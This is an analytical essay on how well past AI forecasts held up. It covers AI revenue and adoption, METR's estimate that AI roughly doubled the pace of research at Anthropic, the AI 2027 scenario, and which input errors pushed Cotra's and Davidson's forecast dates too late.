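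Revenue is a reason to think Acemoglu's 0.7% estimate is too low. An estimate cited by You and Bye puts the generative AI market at close to $200 billion a year, roughly what a 0.7% gain would add to American GDP. Many of those customers are outside the United States, and savings from AI have to exceed its cost before they count as a productivity gain, so the comparison doesn't refute him. But it would be odd if ten years of AI saved American businesses little more than customers worldwide already pay for it each year. The strongest counterargument is that many companies are still experimenting and may not be getting their money's worth.

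### Public concern

The AI Digest participants also forecast what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2% and the result was 0.625%. The share had risen from around 0.4% a year earlier, but much less than participants expected. Those who forecast more than 5% thought job losses and fears about safety would draw attention.

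Epoch AI suspects that many participants chose a small round number such as 1% or 2%. The question made even 2% hard to reach, because people can worry about AI and still think that prices, immigration or the government is a bigger problem. Participants overestimated how quickly AI would become the main issue for voters, but this is much weaker evidence about whether Americans worried about it at all.

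### Why was revenue the one that was too low?

The table gives each forecast's error in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and compares the forecast with the assumption of no change or, for task time, no effect from AI.

| What was forecast | Forecast | Result | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.28 too low | 0.68 too low |
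| Share of US firms using AI, spring 2026 | just over 20% | just over 21% | 0.02 too low | about 0.07 too low |
| Time per task with AI, early 2025 | 24% less | 19% more | 0.19 (benefit too high) | 0.08 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | 0.625% | 0.51 too high | about 0.2 too low |

The revenue forecast was wrong by a factor of nearly two but still much better than assuming no growth. The forecasts of time saved and public concern were worse than assuming no change. The firms' forecasts of their own use don't fit a general pattern of predicting too little revenue growth and too much change in everything else.

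A better explanation is that revenue can grow without many people changing what they do. The share of American firms using AI grew 1.4-fold between November 2025 and October 2026, while the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the difference came from consumers and customers abroad, but a large part must have come from existing customers spending more. A software company that lets agents run all day can pay many times what it paid for chat subscriptions. Public opinion can't grow this way, because a poll counts each person once, however worried they are.

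Companies also pay for AI before they get much out of it. They buy subscriptions and run trials before they reorganise teams, train staff and review AI's output. Revenue should therefore rise before productivity does, so the two errors may be in opposite directions partly because forecasters expected both to rise together. If this is right, productivity gains should become visible over the next few years. If they don't, some of today's revenue came from experiments that customers will eventually stop paying for.

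Many AI Digest participants seem to have based their revenue forecasts on the growth rate of the previous year or two, as most forecasters do, just before coding agents changed that rate. Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain the pattern, because the participants' early dates for human-level AI should have pushed their revenue forecasts up.

### Does the money go back into computing?

Adoption affects forecasts of compute mainly through revenue. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces better AI. Revenue covers a larger share of compute spending at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of July was equivalent to about $16 billion a quarter, more than the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute in the third quarter. OpenAI's annual run rate of just over $40 billion was below the $50 billion it expected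 to spend on compute in 2026, so investors have to cover some of the cost.

Investors fund data centres because they expect revenue later, and a large one takes about two years to build. Revenue forecasts therefore influence how much compute exists well before the revenue arrives. The 2026 chip shortage is what we would expect if suppliers had also planned for too little demand.

Even so, the revenue error would have had a limited effect on a forecast like Cotra's. If spending on compute rises in proportion to revenue, underestimating revenue by 0.28 orders of magnitude lowers the compute forecast by the same amount, which is far less than her error about algorithmic efficiency. The effect could be smaller still, because companies don't have to spend the extra money on their largest training run.

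Over a longer period the effect could be much larger, but growth this fast also has to end. You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal today's world GDP in about six years, which they don't consider a reasonable forecast. Either revenue growth will slow before then, which would also slow growth in what developers can spend on compute, or AI will have changed the economy so much that today's GDP is no longer a sensible limit.

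## Did forecasts allow for AI speeding up AI research?

Revenue from better AI can fund still better AI, but only slowly, because the data centres have to be built first. AI can also speed up progress by doing some of the research. A lab's researchers think of changes to their training methods, write code to test them, run the tests on chips and keep whatever works. If a model writes the test code in an hour instead of two days, the lab can try more ideas. Algorithmic efficiency then rises faster, and the next model is more useful for research than the last.

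Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model takes twelve months of unaided research and that the lab's current model makes research 1.25 times as fast. The next model arrives after 9.6 months. If that one makes research 1.5 times as fast, the one after it arrives eight months later. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first. If each model needs 25% more research than the one before, the same speed-ups keep the interval between models at about twelve months, and AI's help only keeps progress from slowing down.

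Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research into three stages. A better model has to add a lot of research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even when chips for experiments are scarce, and the extra effort has to produce a better model. He asks whether the loop can keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

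Cotra's Bio Anchors gave algorithmic efficiency a fixed path, so methods would improve at the same rate however much of the research AI did. Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model let AI supply part of the research labour, which had a large effect, but only late in the forecast. Alexander's review on Astral Codex Ten puts Davidson's forecast at about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The model's median date for full automation was 2043, so AI would be able to do 20% of jobs only in the late 2030s or around 2040.

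### The scenario for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, a fictional leading AI company focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. By the end of 2026, AI makes the company's software research 1.9 times as fast. Coding is fully automated early in 2027, and superintelligence follows later that year.

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project scored its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It gave each prediction a pace, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. The overall pace was about 65%. This figure averages within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. A plain average gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

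OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the $18 billion predicted in AI 2027. SWE-bench Verified was well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a prediction of 85%. The time horizon at 80% success was either almost exactly on pace or at 66% of the predicted pace, because the originally published curve contained an error. If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would have happened between late 2027 and mid-2029. Expected slower growth in training compute and staff moved this estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

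AI's contribution to research was further behind than most of the scenario, scoring 17%. One of the authors explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had changed their estimate of the starting level, and much less because they had changed the growth rate. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. After the trial, the authors lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their new figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old figure for the start of the scenario, which put events most of a year behind.

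Then they began moving their dates earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI for coding. They now thought METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months, down from five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

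In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) adopted a different method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They estimated the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracted one, and extrapolated the doubling time of the excess. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and three doublings take the speed-up to two, three and then five. This avoids guessing which time horizon amounts to an automated coder, but it depends on knowing the current speed-up, and their estimate of that had already misled them once.

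### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gave a much more direct estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team relied on records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models.

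Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 times or three times wouldn't have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Mowshowitz observes that with public models alone you could argue for a single jump when Mythos came out and no change in the rate before or after it. Including unreleased internal models makes that much harder to argue.

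The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. Under the first explanation, some of the rise after October 2025 reflects abilities that Anthropic's models already had. A slow period at Anthropic before then would also make the later rise look steeper. Any claim about the whole field should therefore give real weight to the 1.4 figure, although Anthropic may have accelerated more than its competitors.

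METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic removed these details on the grounds that they could help other developers go faster, and McCandlish has conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR published the unflattering 1.1 and 1.4 figures, which is some reason to trust its judgment on the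 rest, but the central claim still depends on that judgment.

Anthropic's own estimate had been slightly lower. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

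### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger speed-up of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Training compute didn't grow faster, so all of the acceleration came from better methods. If methods normally supply half to two-thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to two to three times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

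Better methods in turn come from labour and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. She thinks the increase needed today may be about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff report gains of that size. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though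 the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate how much that eightfold rise in code speeds up research, given that coding is only part of the job. Every model he tried gave more than a twofold speed-up from coding agents alone, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The twelvefold figure shouldn't count for much, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, as METR's first trial of programmers showed.

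Most of the gain still seems to come from people trying more things. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described early signs of this. In AI 2027, the speedup instead comes from AI working alone on ever longer tasks. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths at 80% success are more than 100 times those measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

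### Who paid for the experiments?

Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute used for experiments. A lab whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

His formula for software progress, labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, comes from Ryan Greenblatt. Here is what it gives when AI makes researchers more productive:

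| Change | Research labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles labour, chips unchanged | 2× | 1× | 2^0.55 = 1.46× |
| The lab then doubles its chips too | 2× | 2× | 1.46 × 1.37 = 2× |
| The lab relies on labour alone to double progress | 3.5× | 1× | 2× |

In the formula, the value of one extra chip depends on the ratio of labour to compute. When AI doubles labour, an extra chip adds 1.46 times as much progress as before, and its value stays above the original level until the lab has also doubled its chips. If the price per chip is the same however many the lab buys, it therefore makes sense for the lab to respond to a K-fold gain in labour by increasing research compute K-fold. Progress then also rises K-fold, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with the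 other 20% still unexplained.

Tadepalli acknowledges that the weak point is his assumption of a constant chip price. Extra research compute has to come from the market or from the chips that train models and serve customers, and chip rental prices rose by around 60% in 2026. He calculates that AI's part would reach 80% only if the cost of the last chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If costs rose that steeply, a lab whose labour doubled would increase its chips by less than a quarter. Anthropic seems unlikely to have been so constrained, because its total compute was growing several-fold a year.

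METR's figure could also be right if labour's exponent were much larger than 0.55. Tadepalli finds this implausible because Epoch AI estimates that labs spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, the exponent should be below 0.55.

His case also has a gap. Steady growth in research compute already contributed to the earlier rate of progress, so only faster growth can explain an acceleration. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. If that growth was steady, research compute could have grown faster only by taking a rising share of the spending. Public figures don't show whether the share rose, and it can't rise for long because most of the company's compute already goes to research and development.

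The formula does make the other evidence easier to reconcile. If research compute grew in step with labour, methods could improve 2.5 to three times as fast with a labour uplift of the same size, whereas Cotra's calculation requires a four- to ninefold uplift. This smaller uplift is closer to Kwa's estimate and to the fourfold figure from the March poll.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Anthropic might never have bought the extra chips if AI hadn't given its researchers so many more ideas to test, and Tadepalli suspects that is why METR credited AI with the chips' effect. This is a fair way to explain the past year, but it is misleading in a forecast because it hides an input that the lab has to keep buying. Davidson took the roughly twofold speed-up as proof that labour can accelerate progress without running short of compute, which would rule out the strongest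 claims about bottlenecks. If the lab was adding chips all along, the speed-up is much weaker evidence for that conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can afford to keep adding research compute.

### Who forecast it best?

The speed-up attributable to AI depends on the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it. If a twofold acceleration is 80% due to AI on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or 1.7-fold. The table gives AI's part for other combinations.

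| Total acceleration | AI's part if its share is 80% | AI's part if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× (other developers included) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 2× (METR's central estimate) | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 3× (top of METR's range) | 2.4× | 1.6× |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1.7-fold figure and concludes that reality is five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's 1.9-fold speed-up was for software research only, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If better methods normally supply half to two-thirds of progress, a 1.7-fold speed-up in total progress requires software research to go 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast, and by October Anthropic would have passed the level the scenario gave for December 2026. With Tadepalli's share, the software figure is 1.5 to 1.7, and the scenario predicted the speed-up slightly too early.

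The original AI 2027 was therefore about right on this one input, probably to within several months in either direction. The early 2026 revision was worse. It pushed everything later because of a lower starting level, and the group had to undo the change ten months afterwards. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The whole group now expects it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and that date can't be scored yet. The 2027 date also extrapolates from a single company's acceleration, so the dispute over research compute matters more for it than for the 2026 score.

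Most other forecasters expected the speedup too late. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That would be roughly right only if the 1.4 estimate or Tadepalli's share is the more accurate figure. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Davidson correctly forecast that AI would speed up AI research, but his median path was more than a decade late. His best guess is that AI doing half the tasks can multiply labour at most eightfold. On that guess, Cotra's four- to ninefold uplift would mean that AI already does more than a third of research tasks at Anthropic, well past the 20% that his model reaches in the late 2030s. Software research probably became automatable long before the average job did. Davidson now thinks that AI is much better at research than he had realised, and he has moved his dates much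 earlier. He is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after AI has taken over all the research.

Cotra's 2020 model was the furthest off because it allowed for no speed-up at any date, though this had caused only a small error by 2026. Effective compute was already growing by 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, so a year of progress at 1.4 to 1.7 times the old rate adds between half and one extra order of magnitude. That is an upper bound, since AI contributed less in late 2025. But the error grows every year that AI keeps speeding up AI research, and it grows faster if the speed-up increases.

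## Which errors moved the forecast dates most?

AI has noticeably sped up AI research only since late 2025, so omitting that speedup can't explain why Bio Anchors forecast a date about twenty years too late. Most of the error must come from the growth rates and the compute requirement. We know roughly how many orders of magnitude each was off by, but how many years an order of magnitude shifts the forecast depends on the rest of the model. To rank the errors, we have to correct one input at a time and see how far the date moves.

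### One bad parameter?

Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, ignored run length, and "got killed on algorithmic progress". They expected methods to improve 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured 3.0-fold. He thinks correcting this one number would have brought the forecast very close to one that looks sensible today.

We can test this with his own figures. He puts the distance to human-level AI in 2020 at twelve OOMs. He says effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year and actually grew 10.7-fold. If growth is constant, the time needed is:

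> years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

That gives 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold, so the old forecast dates were about ten years too late. The old 3.6 is the product of 1.3 from algorithms and about 2.8 from training compute. Correcting only the algorithms factor to 3.0 gives 8.3-fold growth and 13 years. Correcting only the training compute factor to 3.6 gives 4.6-fold growth and 18 years. Measured in orders of magnitude, where the order of correction doesn't matter, algorithms account for 77% of the error in growth.

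Alexander is right on these figures. But his essay uses 3.6 for both the growth in training compute that Epoch measured and the growth in effective compute that the old forecasts expected. That looks like a slip, and it matters a lot for the result.

### What the old models assumed

Alexander took his numbers from John Crox, who compared the Takeoff Speeds model with newer Epoch data in 2025. Crox gives different totals: 2.5-fold growth a year in the original model and about twelvefold in reality.

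The original settings in his notes give growth of about 2.5-fold a year, well below 3.6. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on chips grows 19%, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run grows about 55%, so training compute grows 1.9-fold a year. Research input to software grows 18% a year, plus a little for population growth, and each doubling of input brings 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grows about 1.25-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives 2.4, and slowly improving hardware raises that to about 2.5.

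Cotra's own growth rates don't support 3.6 as a long-run figure either. From 2025, she forecast that spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would each double about every two and a half years, so effective compute grows 2.3-fold a year. Before 2025 it grows about 3.8-fold a year, because she expected spending to rise from $20 million to $1 billion in five years. Alexander's 3.6 could therefore describe only the first few years of her forecast.

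At growth of 2.5-fold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, which from 2020 gives 2050, Cotra's median. At 3.6-fold a year, it would take until 2042. The exact match with 2050 is partly luck, because the calculation ignores the flattening of her curves over time.

| What is corrected | Years to cross twelve OOMs, Alexander's totals (3.6 and 10.7) | Years, Crox's totals (2.5 and 12) |
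|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6 | 30.2 |
| Algorithms only | 13.0 | 15.8 |
| Training compute only | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| Algorithms' share of the error in growth | 77% | 53% |

By Crox's totals, correcting only the error about algorithms leaves the forecast almost five years too late. The error about training compute was nearly as large, because compute grew about fourfold a year instead of the predicted 1.9-fold. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found from test scores, the error about them would make up about two-thirds of the total.

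The 53% applies to Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model. Cotra's errors about spending and price nearly cancelled out up to 2025, so almost all of her shortfall in effective compute came from algorithms. Alexander's explanation therefore fits the first five years of her forecast better than it fits Davidson's model, although his numbers come from a critique of Davidson's model.

Davidson's two growth rates were both too low, by factors of 2.1 and 2.3, so together they made growth too low by a factor of 4.8. Because these are yearly rates, the error grows to a factor of about 2,500 after five years. Errors in random directions would have partly cancelled, which is why rough estimates often work better than they should. The LessWrong essay *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* explains that if five inputs are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically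 off by a factor of about 4.6, not 32.

### Re-running the Takeoff Speeds model

Assuming a constant growth rate across a fixed gap leaves out the ceilings in Davidson's model and AI's help with research. Crox therefore changed the settings in the model itself, starting from a version that predicted full automation of the economy in 2040.

His first update, to the growth rates, moved the forecast date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. For training compute, he mainly assumed faster growth in the share of chips used for the largest run. He left total spending on chips unchanged because he thought the AI boom had not yet raised world chip production much. He also adjusted the inputs to hardware research so that FLOP per dollar would improve by 35% to 60% a year. For software, he kept the 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research input but raised the growth in that input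 from 18% to 140% a year, so efficiency would grow about 3x a year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

He then restored the original growth rates and changed only the compute requirement, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms. This moved full automation to 2032. With both changes, the model gave late 2028.

| Change to the model | Full automation | Years earlier than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 0 |
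| Faster growth only | late 2034 | about 5 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 | about 8 |
| Both | late 2028 | about 11 |

The lower requirement moves the date more than faster growth does, whichever is corrected first. Correcting the requirement first moves the date by eight years, and then correcting the growth rates moves it by another three. In the opposite order, the growth rates move it by five years and the requirement by six. Averaging the two orders attributes seven of the eleven years to the requirement and four to the growth rates. If algorithms were 53% of the error in growth, they explain only about two of the eleven years.

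With Epoch's numbers alone, Davidson's model gives late 2034, not the 2030 that Alexander reports. Crox got 2030 by averaging three scenarios, and in all three he also lowered the requirement. He credits the growth rates with about half of the change.

Cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² saves six years, more than simple division would suggest. The cut is 3.7 OOMs, which should save only about three and a half years at twelvefold annual growth. The ceilings probably explain part of the difference. Davidson caps the largest run at 10% of the world's chips, and with the original settings it reaches that cap around 2029. After that, training compute grows only about 25% a year, so any remaining OOMs take much longer to cross. Faster growth brings the cap closer, while a lower requirement can put full automation within reach before growth slows much.

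AI's help with research accounts for the other part of the shift. Davidson assumed a fixed gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them, so lowering the threshold for full automation also lowers the threshold for 20%. With Crox's changes, AI reaches 20% in 2026 instead of 2036, and from then on it contributes more and more to its own improvement. In the updated model, effective compute then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. The last few orders of magnitude take very little time, so the date depends mostly on when AI starts to do a sizeable share of the work.

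### A guess of 2.5%

Crox derived the lower requirement from what AI could already do. He estimated that the best models of late 2024, such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. He based this on the published size of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, at most three years of algorithmic efficiency growth at Epoch's rate, and the prices companies charged for the closed models. He then guessed that these models could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two OOMs and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. On that scale, 2.5% is a little over five OOMs short of full automation, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

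There wasn't much evidence for the 2.5%. On METR's RE-Bench, the best models of late 2024 matched researchers who had worked for about four hours. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed expected most of the early automation to be in software engineering. Crox admitted that the number is hard to ground in data and thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

That range has a fairly small effect on the date. The requirement would be about 10³³ FLOP if the models could do 1% of research tasks and about 3 × 10³¹ if they could do 10%, a difference of 1.5 OOMs, or about seventeen months at twelvefold annual growth. By contrast, rejecting the original setting moved the date by years. Under that setting, AI could do 1% of tasks only at about 10³⁰ effective FLOP, three OOMs above the models of 2024.

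A more serious problem is that Crox used an estimated share of AI research tasks to set a compute requirement for the whole economy. Davidson's model treats AI research as easier to automate than the economy as a whole, so when AI can do 20% of research tasks, it can do only about 6% of all tasks. At the same ratio, 2.5% of research tasks would be less than 1% of all tasks, and the requirement would be at least 10³³ FLOP. That delays the date by about eight months at twelvefold growth, and longer if growth slows.

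The width of the gap is just as uncertain. In his conservative scenario, Crox assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes eight orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement at 10³⁵. He also assumed much slower growth, and full automation came in the mid-2030s.

So far the guess has held up. Crox's central scenario had AI able to automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026. If AI has multiplied research labour at Anthropic at least fourfold, as Cotra calculates, then on Davidson's assumptions it already does more than a third of the tasks there. Even a 2.5-fold increase would imply about a quarter. But this evidence covers only one kind of work at one company, so we can infer very little from it about the rest of the economy.

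We also can't treat the requirement and algorithmic efficiency as separate errors, because Crox used algorithmic efficiency to calculate the requirement. His 10²⁷ effective FLOP includes threefold yearly efficiency gains since 2022. With Davidson's 1.3-fold gains, the same models would have about eight times less effective compute, and the requirement calculated from them would also be about eight times lower. The gap between the models and the requirement would stay the same. Crox changed that gap because of what the models could do.

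Other forecasters have moved their dates a long way by changing the compute requirement. In an online discussion of Bio Anchors, one of them reported that replacing only Cotra's distribution of requirements with one they considered more reasonable brought the median to around 2030. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* says that Daniel Kokotajlo's main improvement to Cotra's model was to drop the anchors and use his own estimates of the compute needed. According to the essay, estimating that compute is the hard part of the forecast, and the part Cotra got seriously wrong.

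Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. This is some reason to doubt that her estimate of algorithmic progress was what ruined the forecast, although most of the evidence on language models came later.

Epoch AI's forecasting model used scaling laws and newer data to change both the compute requirement and the growth rates. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the model's median as 2036, which is later than the 2029 in some other accounts but still fourteen years before Cotra's. Without a run that changes only one of the two, nobody can say how much each contributed to the fourteen-year difference.

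### The superforecasters' mistake was spending

Alexander's explanation fails for the XPT superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar kept Cotra's model and her distribution of requirements but replaced her other inputs with the tournament's medians. This moved the median date for transformative AI to about 2090, with only a 35% chance by 2070.

The input for algorithms required some guesswork, because the tournament's question covered only ImageNet up to 2030, while the model needs a rate that holds until 2100.

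Spending on the largest training run contributed most to the forty-year delay, followed by the price of compute. Even their optimistic forecast, in which spending starts at $70 million in 2025 and takes more than six years to double, puts the largest run at no more than $1.3 billion in 2050. Cotra expected roughly that much in 2025, and she expected spending to be hundreds of times higher by 2050, close to her ceiling of 1% of GDP.

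The superforecasters' forecasts imply that training compute would grow by 0.12 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, with 0.05 from spending that doubles every six years and 0.07 from their price forecast. Epoch estimates that it grew by about 0.6 OOM a year. The difference of 0.48 OOM a year is as large as Epoch's estimate of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is threefold. So even if the superforecasters had expected no algorithmic progress, that error would only have equalled their error about training compute.

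They expected faster progress in algorithms than Cotra did. Hadshar tested slowing their rate as Cotra had slowed hers, and the dates did not change significantly.

None of this shows whether spending mattered more than the requirement, because the tournament had no question about the requirement. The superforecasters might have estimated it very differently. Hadshar also warns that the result does not represent their beliefs, because the superforecasters' own dates were later.

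The error that moved the date most therefore differs by forecast. Among the growth inputs, Cotra's main error was in algorithms, the superforecasters' was in spending, and Davidson's was split almost evenly between algorithms and training compute.

### Compute gets credit for better algorithms

The 53% for Davidson's model is probably too low, because outsiders seem to have overestimated the training compute of recent models. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by dividing the compute an older method would need to match a new model by the compute the new model used, so overestimating the new model's compute makes the efficiency gain look smaller.

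Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2023 methods would have needed 10²⁸ FLOP to match a model released in 2026. If outsiders think the model used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they calculate a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. If it really used 10²⁶, the gain was 100-fold. The model has 10²⁸ effective FLOP in both cases, but the outsiders credit compute with a factor of four that came from algorithms.

This is a real problem because Kaplan has said that public estimates were too high. If outsiders' estimates of training compute are two to four times too high for recent models, as Nesov's for the Opus 4 series may have been, and about right for models three years older, then measured growth in training compute was too high by 0.1 to 0.2 OOM a year, and measured algorithmic progress was too low by the same amount. Correcting Crox's figures for this would raise algorithms' share of the error in growth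 from 53% to between 68% and 83%.

So Alexander's 77% may be about right, although the slip in his numbers isn't a good reason to believe it. The adjustment holds only if outsiders' estimates of training compute got worse over time. If they had always overestimated it fourfold, they would have the starting level wrong but the growth rate right, and the share would stay at 53%.

Forecasters who follow the labs closely also attribute a larger share of overall progress to algorithms than Crox's figures do. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in 2026, guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, with more compute and more spending on data supplying the rest. Threefold algorithmic growth out of a twelvefold total is only 44%, measured in orders of magnitude. If training compute was overestimated fourfold over three years and total progress is unchanged, the algorithmic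 share rises to 63%.

At 80%, training compute would have grown only 1.6-fold a year, more slowly than Davidson's model assumed, so algorithms would explain more than the whole error in growth. That figure seems too extreme for the entire period since 2020, because estimates for the early models rest on better information, but it is easier to believe for 2025 and 2026.

Outsiders' statistical fits can introduce a similar bias even when every compute figure is correct. If the labs with the best methods also do the largest runs, the fit will attribute some of the gains from better methods to run size and underestimate the rate of algorithmic progress. If labs that are short of chips work hardest on efficiency, the bias goes the other way. Both have probably happened, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

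### Why no split is exact

Even perfect records of training compute would not give a single correct figure for the share of the forecasting error due to algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes better software as a shift in the curve that relates training compute to capability, so that a model reaches the same capability with, say, a third of the compute. One number can describe this gain only if the shift is the same at every size of training run, and Davidson's point about scale-dependent algorithms is that it often isn't. The share assigned to algorithms therefore depends on the size of run at which researchers measure the gain.

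The share also depends on the period. All the calculations above use constant yearly rates, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, according to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. If part of that drop comes from methods the company had developed earlier but not yet used in a large run, an estimate that stops in 2025 will understate the contribution of algorithms, and one that covers only 2026 will overstate it. In the comments on backslashN's post, Nesov suspects something similar at Anthropic, where he thinks new methods raised effective compute about threefold in one step after the company had pretrained Fable 5. At Epoch's average rate, that gain would take a year.

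To settle any of this, researchers need models with known training compute and capability. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public records of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026 and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

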